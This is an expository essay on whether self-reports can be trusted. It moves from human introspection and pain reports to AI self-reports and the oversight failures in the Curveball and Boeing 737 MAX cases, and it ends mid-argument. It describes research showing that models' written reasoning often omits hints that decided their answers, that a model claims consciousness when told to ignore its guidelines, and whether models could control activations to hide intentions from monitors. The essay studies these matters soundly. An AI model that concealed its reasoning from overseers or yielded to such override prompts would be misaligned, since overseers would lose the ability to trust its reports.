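Someone who cannot say why she chose a pair of socks may still know how they look to her, or that her back hurts. Schwitzgebel (2007) draws this distinction in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, but argues that people often make large mistakes about their present experience too, even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is vision. Most people he asks say that they see a fairly wide area clearly at any moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. Yet the eye detects shapes and colours precisely only in the central one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. In a demonstration he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, someone stares straight ahead, holds a playing card out to one side, and slowly moves it inwards. Most people are surprised by how close to the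 centre the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel suspects that people make this mistake because they look straight at whatever they ask themselves about. They look at a stapler, then a pen, find each one clear, and conclude that both were clear all along.

He also describes a time when he was left with the dishes again and his wife told him he seemed angry. He examined his feelings, found no anger and said so, but he thinks he is usually wrong on such occasions because she reads his face better than he introspects.

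Defenders of introspection can answer some of this. Schwitzgebel himself accepts that the card test measures eyesight and not experience, which the brain might fill in from memory and general knowledge. He also accepts that people can hardly be wrong about some obvious matters, such as whether they are experiencing red when they look at a bright red object in good light. Several of his harder questions are very general, such as whether joy always has the same core, and people may disagree about these because their experiences differ.

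A dentist's questions also vary in difficulty. "Does it hurt when I tap this?" is close to the case of the red object, and a patient is unlikely to get it wrong. "Is it a burning pain or a throbbing one?" is harder to answer. "Has it been worse this month than last?" also depends on memory.

### Whether anyone can check introspection

If Schwitzgebel's wife can show that he is angry when he thinks he isn't, then other people can sometimes check an introspective report. Goldman argued in 1997 that nobody can establish the reliability of introspection independently. His argument runs roughly as follows:

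1. Scientific evidence must come from public methods, which different investigators can use to answer the same question.
2. Introspection is private, because only the subject can introspect her own experience.
3. A private method might still be acceptable if public methods could show that it is reliable.
4. Public methods cannot show this for introspection, because every way of finding out what someone is experiencing depends at some point on introspective reports.
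5. So science must give up either introspective reports or the demand for public methods, including the weaker version in step 3.

Goldman gave up the demand that science use public methods, because cognitive scientists regularly rely on what their subjects tell them. Someone who cared more about public methods could accept the same reasoning but keep the demand and stop using those reports as evidence.

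The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini rejects step 2. *Scientific Methods Must Be Public* lists him among the "publicists", who think that methods based on people's reports about themselves are as public as any others in science. He compares the person reporting to a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer in a furnace. Nobody can put a hand inside the furnace, but everyone can read the thermometer, and the reading is the scientist's evidence. In *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, an online discussion, he quotes Goldman's contrary view that the private event is itself evidence. Piccinini seems to be right. Johansson's raters could not experience the participants' choices, but they could all examine the same explanations, and another laboratory could repeat the experiment.

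His comparison also counts against step 4. The first people to make thermometers had no independent way of knowing the true temperature. They compared thermometers with one another, and with events such as the melting of ice, until the readings were consistent. Scientists can check reports of experience in much the same way. If a report fits a person's behaviour, what is happening to her and what other people say in the same situation, it has passed tests that it could have failed.

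But these tests might never expose a mistake that everyone makes in the same way. Suppose everyone believes the area they see clearly is twice as wide as it is. Their reports would still agree with one another and change in a regular way when an experimenter dimmed the lights. Step 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about all introspective errors, but it may be true of errors that everyone shares.

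Dennett proposed that scientists treat a report as evidence of how things seem to the subject and leave open whether things really are that way. They can then still require public methods without deciding whether introspection is reliable. If a participant says "I chose her for her dark hair," that is good evidence of how the choice seems to the participant, even if the participant chose the blonde.

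Dennett's proposal works well for explanations like this one, but less well for experience itself. When someone says that the whole desk looks clear to her, scientists may want to know what her experience is like as well as what she believes about it, and Schwitzgebel thinks the two can differ. The proposal also requires the subject to be sincere, because a patient who lies about her pain has not said how things seem to her. And a dentist cannot leave open for long whether a patient is in pain, since she has to decide whether to give an injection.

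That leaves step 1, with the weaker demand in step 3. If a method had to be validated without relying on it, perception would fail too, as Alston found when he studied circular arguments. A more reasonable demand is that reports pass whatever independent tests exist.

### Tests that pain reports can pass

Alston described a case for trusting people's reports about themselves without assuming that they have any special authority. When someone says that she is depressed, or that she is thinking about her income tax, later events tend to confirm it. When people can check such reports independently, the reports are almost always correct.

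Pain reports have many connections of this kind. Patients who report a bad toothache tend to chew on the other side, sleep badly, and report less pain after an anaesthetic. An experimenter can test the connection between pain reports and a stimulus more precisely by touching a volunteer's arm with a probe at five different temperatures, in an order the volunteer doesn't know. If the volunteer rates each hotter temperature as more painful, the result is unlikely to be luck, since random ratings would produce that order on average only once in 120 attempts.

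Doctors often ask patients to rate their pain from 0, for no pain, to 10, for the worst pain imaginable. If a patient's ratings put five temperatures in the correct order, that would show that her ratings follow something real, but not that a rating of 7 is accurate. A patient who adds 2 points to every rating would still put the temperatures in order. Nobody can directly compare the pain one patient rates 7 with the pain another rates 7, and patients may have imagined very different worst pains.

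Comparisons avoid part of the problem. If one patient's rating falls from 8 to 4 after treatment, her pain has probably eased, as long as she used the scale the same way both times. Suppose the true average pain in a drug trial is 3 among patients who take the drug and 5 among those who take a dummy pill. If every patient overstates their pain by 2 points, the reported averages are 5 and 7, but the drug still appears to reduce pain by 2 points. Patients must not know which pill they received, because those who know they are taking the real drug may change how they rate their pain.

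Reports and bodily measures sometimes disagree. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people agreed to a second series of electric shocks after being given either a good reason to continue or a poor one. Those with a poor reason learned faster during the shocks and showed weaker electrical responses in the skin, as though the shocks hurt them less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that the participants could not report a change in themselves. But skin responses also depend on how anxious or alert people are, so these participants may have been calmer and felt just as much pain.

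A brain scan doesn't settle such disagreements by itself, because researchers have to scan people who say they are in pain to find out which brain activity goes with pain. They can then use what they learn from many people as evidence about one person, just as a dentist uses other patients' reports about similar teeth.

The International Association for the Study of Pain says clinicians should respect a person's report of an experience as pain. This rule is sensible, but it cannot make the reports accurate. Alston compared a standard that declared all beliefs of some type correct to a city council ordinance declaring all public housing free of rats.

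### Answers from patients who cannot speak

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but give no sign of awareness, a condition called the vegetative state. Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman with this diagnosis. The scan showed activity in an area involved in planning movement when they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and in areas involved in finding one's way when they asked her to imagine walking through her home. Healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions showed the same patterns. Some critics suggested that the words might have triggered the activity without any awareness.

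Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, used the method to ask questions. They scanned 54 patients who were vegetative or showed only slight signs of awareness, and five could produce the patterns on request. One of the five then answered questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other. He answered five of six correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. This is much harder to explain as an automatic reaction to words, because he had to know the answer to produce the right pattern.

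Someone who answered five yes-or-no questions at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. The man's five answers are therefore strong evidence that he understood the questions and could reply. They are weaker evidence that he could describe his pain accurately, because a man may remember his father's name and still be confused about what he feels. But if he said that he was in pain, his doctors would have far more reason to act than they had before the scan.

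The scans reveal much less about the patients who did not respond. They may have been unaware, but they may also have been deaf, asleep, unable to understand the instructions, or unwilling to follow them.

### When disbelief is the mistake

Doubting a report that can't be checked can do harm, even though it protects the hearer from being fooled. For example, a doctor who wrongly disbelieves a patient's report of pain leaves it untreated and may miss its cause.

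Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote about monitoring speakers) showed in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that disbelief can also wrong the speaker. She called it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. In Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who truthfully denies a charge of rape. The jurors reach a false conclusion, and they also insult him by not trusting him to tell others what he knows. An honest mistake about a speaker's reliability is not testimonial injustice, because it doesn't come from prejudice.

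Prejudice can lead a doctor to give some patients' reports of pain less weight than they deserve. Suppose a patient is three times as likely to report severe pain if she has it as if she doesn't. A doctor who started at even odds should be 75% confident that she is in severe pain after hearing her report. If he assumes she is only 1.2 times as likely, he will be about 55% confident. A doctor who prescribes strong painkillers only when he is at least 70% confident would then withhold them.

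Before hearing a report of pain, a listener may already expect some people to feel less of it than others. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which 222 white medical students and trainee doctors judged the pain of a Black patient and a white patient in two invented cases. About half accepted at least one false statement about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who accepted more of these statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less appropriate treatment for it. Because the cases were invented, the experiment cannot show how often this happens in hospitals, or how the participants would respond to a real patient who told them they were wrong.

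A doctor may have trouble discovering that he distrusts patients too much, because he may hear only about the times he was fooled. If he believes a patient who is exaggerating, he may later find out, for example by learning that she sold the painkillers. If he sends an honest patient home, she may go to another doctor, and he won't learn that he was wrong to doubt her.

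## AI systems' reports about themselves

A doctor who doubts a patient's report of pain knows that people feel pain, but someone who reads a chatbot's description of its own states may not know whether it has any such states. In June 2022 a Google engineer published transcripts in which the company's chatbot, LaMDA, described a deep fear of being switched off. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, recounts the case and observes that chatbots usually deny being conscious but may claim to be if someone tells them to ignore their guidelines.

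Chatbots of this kind are language models, which are neural networks that produce text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In post-training, they then train it on example conversations and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A model can therefore learn to produce "I feel" from the writing of people who felt things, and later learn how to describe itself from its developers' examples.

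### Testimony or an instrument reading

In Craig's terms, a chatbot might be an informant, like the owner of the wet umbrella, or only a source of information, like the umbrella. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people already treat chatbots as informants. They dispute a chatbot's answers, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. But if the chatbot produces "I find this problem interesting", they dismiss the sentence without considering it. Petruzella calls this inconsistent, because if training on human writing makes that sentence worthless, the chatbot's statement that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 should be worthless too.

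Petruzella considers the best objection to this argument, which is that the two statements have different histories. Writing about 1066 goes back, through historians and chroniclers, to the battle, so a model trained on it can pass on evidence about the battle. People's writing about their feelings goes back to their own feelings, not the model's. Petruzella replies that nobody can trace a person's report of a feeling back to the feeling either. That may be true of a single report, but human reports of pain can pass independent tests, such as ranking hidden temperatures correctly.

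Whether a reader treats a chatbot's report about itself as an instrument reading or as testimony, she needs evidence that the report depends on the state it describes. If she treats the chatbot as an instrument, she can learn from its output as Piccinini's scientist learns from a thermometer in a furnace. She has to calibrate it, though she doesn't have to worry about its sincerity. If she treats the output as testimony, she might claim a default entitlement to believe it. But developers choose examples of what a chatbot should say about itself, and if she knows this, she has a possible defeater.

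### What a self-report must do to count as evidence

Šekrst takes two conditions from philosophy. The reference condition requires the "I" in a report to refer to the system that produced it. The causation condition requires the reported state to help produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition because it would sound the same if it were not raining.

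Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state must be true.
2. **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that it would change if the state did. A model that describes itself as a language model only because developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
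3. **Internality.** The state must not influence the description through text the model has already produced. A model that rereads its own strange answers and concludes that something is wrong fails this criterion.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as its own state before or while it describes it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The cause is internal, but the network may have registered nothing until the word came out.

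Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for the fourth.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, instead propose a comparison with outsiders. They count a process as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Nisbett and Wilson applied a similar standard to people when they compared readers' explanations of their ratings with strangers' guesses.

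These tests can give different results for the same report. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how often the program picks improbable words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the answer.

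Suppose a model's sentences become odd at high temperatures, and it correctly answers "high" because they are odd.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comşa and Shanahan's lightweight definition | Pass | A causal chain links the temperature to the answer |
| Šekrst's causation condition | Pass | A different temperature would have led to a different answer |
| Lindsey's internality criterion | Fail | The chain runs through the written sentence |
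| Song and colleagues' comparison | Fail | An outsider could read the sentence and judge as well |

Song and colleagues compare such a model to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on her while she slept, and correctly says she has a fever. Her statement is useful, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

The models Song and colleagues tested did worse than this. They used two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models and two of Google's Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the temperature, the models nearly always called it "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second test, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no better than other models did, and none beat chance.

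However, temperature may be unusually hard for a model to report. The program applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the words already chosen may be the only trace of it that reaches the network.

### Reports about choices

Binder and colleagues reported a more positive result in *Looking Inward* (2024). A model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). But Binder and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the task, and it may have succeeded by simulating its own answer without representing anything about itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possibility, that a model predicts its own outputs better than another model's merely because the two differ in their training data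 or design.

Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied whether models could explain choices whose causes the experimenters had trained into them. For example, an experimenter might invent a character who is choosing a washing machine, and give random weights to features such as noise and price. She would train a model on the character's choices without stating the weights, then ask it in a separate conversation how much each feature matters. Because the weights are random, guessing what a sensible buyer would want would produce poor answers. Plunkett found that models could report the weights accurately, and that training them to explain some choices improved their explanations of others.

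*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models and followed them through training. The largest model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices.

| Correlation in the largest model | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Between its choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
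| Between its choices and the weights it reported | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model to report the weights. Two smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. Skill at a task is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe how it performs the task.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs of accurate reporting inside the models. They measured how much each part of a network contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. A hearer with access to the network could use this similarity as a sign of accuracy without understanding the report. However, they have shown that it works only in a narrow setting, where they could compare every report with the model's choices.

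Even accurate reports of this kind may not come from observing a decision as it happens. Singh and colleagues note, as Plunkett's team acknowledged, that the models may have stored facts about their own preferences during training. A person who says she always buys the cheapest machine may similarly be remembering a fact about herself. Her report can help a hearer predict her next purchase either way, but if she is relying on memory, it would not reveal a sudden change in how she chooses.

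### Reports about injected concepts

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether its Claude models could report a change he made inside them. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a request to talk about a particular word, subtracted its average activations for other words, and treated the difference as a representation of that word's concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

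Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have learned of the injection by reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model would normally answer "no" did not make it say "yes" more often.

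A hundred trials without a false alarm rule out a false alarm rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the model reports an injection, the likelihood ratio is therefore at least about 7, which would raise a hearer's confidence that there was one from 50% to about 87%. If it reports none, the ratio is about 0.8, which would lower that confidence only from 50% to 44%. In one trial where the model missed the injection, Lindsey had injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

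Even when the model named the right concept, it often added details that Lindsey could not verify, such as a claim that the thought felt overly intense. Models without post-training raised many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it did not belong. The model described the word as an accident, but when he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. Its report depended on an internal state, as the grounding criterion requires, but Lindsey had made the report false by tampering with that state. Johansson's participants likewise defended choices they had not made.

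Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, an injection was the only unusual event, so a model could succeed by responding to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. People outside Anthropic cannot access the activations of Lindsey's models, so they used open-weight models instead. Two of these, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections. But both often mistook the strange prompt for an injection, and neither could reliably tell the two apart when given a separate answer for each.

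They also re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did at least as well as the models, so the task did not require privileged access.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that required models to do more than notice something odd. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". The text was the same whether or not they injected a concept, and they scored only the first thing the model produced. For each model, they selected concepts on which it had done well in earlier trials.

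| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would have been right 10% of the time. The results behind the averages varied widely. When the researchers labelled the positions with digits in a shuffled order, Llama wrongly reported a position in 87% of the trials without an injection. The researchers also identified small groups of components that influence whether a model reports a change, and others that influence which position it gives. Changing the activity of these components changed the reports.

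These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The models in Zou's experiment had to locate a change, while those in Singh's had to say whether it came from an injection or a prompt. Similarly, a person can point to where it hurts without knowing whether an injury or an infection is causing the pain. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states, which reliable detection alone would not provide.

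Researchers disagree more sharply about whether models can identify a concept that someone has injected into them. Singh and colleagues report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think models notice something abnormal but cannot identify the concept. Lindsey, however, found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes could. Outsiders cannot repeat Lindsey's experiment on that model, so they have to take his results partly on trust.

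### Where a model's self-descriptions come from

An experimenter can inject the concept of bread into a model, but nobody knows how to switch consciousness on or off to see whether the model's answer changes. Šekrst instead traced where models' statements about consciousness come from. She used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had released copies saved during training. She gave the same forty items to copies from 66 points in the first phase of training and from three stages of post-training. She also counted relevant phrases in the training text.

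The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion words and word-pieces of Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion in a collection close to OLMo 2's initial training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations from its post-training. Before training on those conversations, OLMo 2 gave "feelings" a 0.1% chance of coming next after "As an AI language model, I don't have", and afterwards a 25% chance. Its developers then trained it on judgements about which answers were better. This reduced how often it claimed an inner life in response to direct questions, from 25% to 12%.

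The finished model's answers depended heavily on how Šekrst asked. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to the plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with jogs through a park and walks by a river.

People who judge a model's answers cannot see whether it has any inner states. Training on their judgments therefore would not correct false denials, and the model would deny having inner states at the same rate whether or not it had them. A denial produced only by this training has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of an affirmation, and Šekrst concludes that trained denials are as inadmissible as trained affirmations.

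She does not claim to have ruled out a role for inner states. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states. She would accept a model's report if it stayed the same however the question was framed, if its "I" consistently referred to the system, and if researchers could change it by changing an independently identified internal state. She thinks Lindsey's experiment partly meets the last requirement, though only for injected concepts. Her own models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and she says her data do not settle how far to trust reports from much larger systems.

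Petruzella also wants to treat affirmations and denials alike, but would give both some initial weight and then compare them with the system's behaviour, its design and what researchers find inside it. Some people with depersonalisation disorder sincerely say that they lack an inner life, although they still have experiences. This is a good reason not to trust denials more than affirmations, but it does not show that either deserves any weight, because two reports that provide no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1) also deserve equal treatment.

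Petruzella gives the example of a passage in which Claude expressed detailed uncertainty about whether it cared about a philosophical problem, and suggests that training does not obviously explain such specific uncertainty. But developers can train a model to express uncertainty as well as denial. Šekrst points out that Anthropic, in its published constitution for its models, asks for uncertainty about consciousness instead of assertion or denial. She has the better case about the reports she studied. For larger systems, the likelihood ratio is unknown, which is a reason to run the tests that she and Petruzella both want.

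### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help a model reach the answer, much as writing down a carried digit helps a person add. Readers also take it as a report of why the model gave that answer, but it can be wrong about that even when it helps the model solve the problem. For example, Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate.

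Yanda Chen and colleagues tested such reports in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a method like Nisbett and Wilson's. They gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint led a model to switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

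Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint decided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, then finds no mention of the hint in the reasoning. If the model never mentions a hint that had no effect, her estimate should fall only to 43%. These figures apply to models from early 2025 and to simple hints, which a model can follow without writing anything down. A model may depend more on its written steps in a long calculation. Researchers can test this by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

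Written reasoning would be less trustworthy if models could hide their intentions by deliberately controlling their internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested four models for such control. Each model repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score based on its activations, without being told how it was calculated. In one test, the activations became more positive whether the scores rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or were random. Other tests found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

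Lindsey did find that models had some control over what they represented when he named the target. While copying an unrelated sentence, Claude models represented a word more strongly if he told them to think about the word than if he told them not to. Aoki's models had a much harder task, because they had to discover what to change from the scores alone.

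## Overseers who cannot verify what they are told

An overseer is a person or body that is responsible for another party's conduct and depends on reports from that party or those close to it. Auditors, ministers who act on intelligence reports, and engineers who supervise AI systems are often in this position. A reader who doubts a chatbot's account of its own reasoning can usually ignore it, but a regulator who doubts a manufacturer's safety report still has to decide whether the product may go on sale.

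An overseer cannot suspend judgement as an ordinary hearer can, because doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose an aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft at a cost of £50 million, or let it fly and risk an accident that would cost £5 billion. She should ground it whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%, so she should ground it even if she is 98% sure that it is safe.

The manufacturer she oversees also produces most of her evidence. It decides which tests to run, records the results and writes the summary, and it usually knows what she will look for. It can mislead her with true statements, as the estate agent did by not mentioning the damp.

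### The auditor regress

An overseer who cannot check a manufacturer's report herself can send an inspector, but she then depends on the inspector's word instead. She may want a second inspector to check the first, and so on. This is the auditor regress, in which each new inspector only changes whose word she depends on.

An overseer who cannot check a manufacturer's claims can still learn a great deal from an inspector who examines the products. Suppose one product in ten has a serious fault, and the inspector finds 80% of the faults in the products he examines and never raises a false alarm. If he examines every product, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If he examines only half and repeats the manufacturer's assurance about the rest, he finds 40% of the faults, and a clean report lowers the chance only to about 6%. If he examines none and always repeats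 the assurance, the chance stays at 10%, however many auditors confirm that he filled in his forms correctly.

The overseer therefore needs somebody in the chain of auditors to look at the product, and she needs better reasons to trust that person than she had to trust the manufacturer. The chain doesn't have to be endless, but there is a danger that everyone in it will assume somebody else has looked.

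### Curveball

Between January 2000 and September 2001, an American military intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. According to *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* in the Los Angeles Times, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed on what he said, and the CIA never had access to him.

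The military service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge the source's credibility. The analysts could assess whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he said he had been. They found it plausible, and the military service took their acceptance as validation of the source, although nobody on the American side had established that he had the access he claimed.

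In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The following February, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council the same. According to the National Security Archive, both major official American investigations found that he relied on CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from an informant code-named Curveball. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons factories, and in May 2004 the CIA declared Curveball's reports fabricated.

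The analysts had relied on a poor indicator property, the technical detail in his account. A chemical engineer could describe plausible equipment whether or not he had ever seen it in use, so the detail was good evidence of his training but much weaker evidence that the factories existed.

The reports also seemed to have more independent support than they did. The agencies cited several sources, but all except Curveball had supplied only one report each on the factories. American intelligence had issued a notice five months earlier that one of these sources was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and it was used again. Four independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to almost 99%, while one alone would raise it only to 75%. A minister who read "multiple sources" could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

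Evidence against Curveball did reach the analysts, who explained it away. Photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the vehicles took, and some analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA interpreted years of unsuccessful searches by inspectors as a sign that the factories were well hidden. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the factories exist, and thinks a search would have a 40% chance of finding them if they did. An unsuccessful search should lower his confidence to 71%. If he thinks inspectors could never find them, his confidence should stay at 80%. The search gives him no reason to be more confident in either case.

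After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said some of the parts were like those he had described. Anyone who took this as confirmation repeated Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

The analysts had some excuse for suspecting Iraq, which had concealed a large biological weapons programme until 1995. That history justified a high starting probability, but it didn't make Curveball more reliable. CIA officers had serious doubts about him before Powell's speech, but nobody told Powell. He could not have questioned Curveball himself, but he could have asked for a weaker statement if he had known about the doubts.

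### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Curveball's American readers knew too little about their source, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had dealt with Boeing for decades and had legal power over it. The FAA still certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 with a fatal flaw. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

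*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Readers may want to allow for the staff's politics, but the staff had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, as well as two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers. Much of this was evidence that the companies had not prepared for a regulator.

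The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, the programme's lead administrator was a company vice-president. The FAA has a sensible reason for this arrangement, since Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else and the agency could not afford to repeat all their work. But the arrangement makes the auditor regress circular, because a regulator who wants to confirm what Boeing has said may be asking another Boeing employee.

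Better engineers alone would not have solved this problem. AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, summarises the committee's finding that people within Boeing raised concerns about the safety of MCAS, but the company dismissed them or dealt with them inadequately. The company's reports as a whole were insincere, or at least incomplete, and the FAA was unable to notice what they left out. The committee attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

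Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee answered that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulations were at fault. Both claims could be true. A compliance inspection establishes only that an aircraft satisfies the rules, so the overseer still needs a reason to think that compliant aircraft are safe.

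The first crash also involved an incomplete report from one crew to the next. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft, and MCAS had pushed its nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to that control, and they landed safely. Their captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the remedy, which might have saved the next crew. Later, a mechanic produced photographs that supposedly documented his work on the sensor, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. The investigators could check the photographs without relying on his word, so they could disprove his claim to have documented the repair, whereas the captain's omission left no claim to disprove.

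### Overseeing AI systems

People who oversee AI systems may have less access than the FAA had. A developer can record everything a language model writes and every number it computes, but may be unable to tell whether a long program the model wrote is safe. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, and they expect people to depend on AI systems that depend on other AI systems. They propose that trustworthy systems should show competence, make claims that others could disprove if they were wrong, and behave in ways that would count as intellectually virtuous in a person. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems.

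An overseer can test competence on questions with known answers, but many decisions have none. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, suggest testing how easily a recommendation changes. Suppose a manager asks a model which of two suppliers to choose. The procedure goes through four steps:

1. Ask the same question repeatedly.
2. Change details that should make no difference, such as the order of the suppliers.
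3. Make the situation more specific, for instance by adding that the company is small.
4. Extend the question to broader or related situations.

A recommendation that changes at either of the first two steps has no warrant on this test. One that changes only at the third has conditional warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc tried the procedure on 100 choices between two options. In all seven models they tested, people tended to agree more on the recommendations with higher ratings, and the relationship was statistically significant in six.

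They call the result a "reliance certificate", but it doesn't let a weaker party confirm that the recommendation is right, unlike the factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them. A model that always favours the more expensive supplier could pass every step. Checking whether people agree with the model wouldn't expose the error either if they shared its bias. The manager learns how far she can vary the question before the answer changes, which is useful if she already has some reason to trust the model on questions of this kind.

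### Debate before a weaker judge

An overseer who cannot find a mistake in a model's work may still recognise it once someone points it out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. When they disagree about a complicated claim, one system picks out the part it disputes, and they argue about that part. They keep narrowing the dispute in this way until the judge can settle it independently.

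Suppose a calculation has 1,000 lines, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one line. He has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake if he picks at random, but if the opposing debater points to the line, he can confirm the mistake in a minute. He doesn't have to trust her, because a false accusation would fail the same check.

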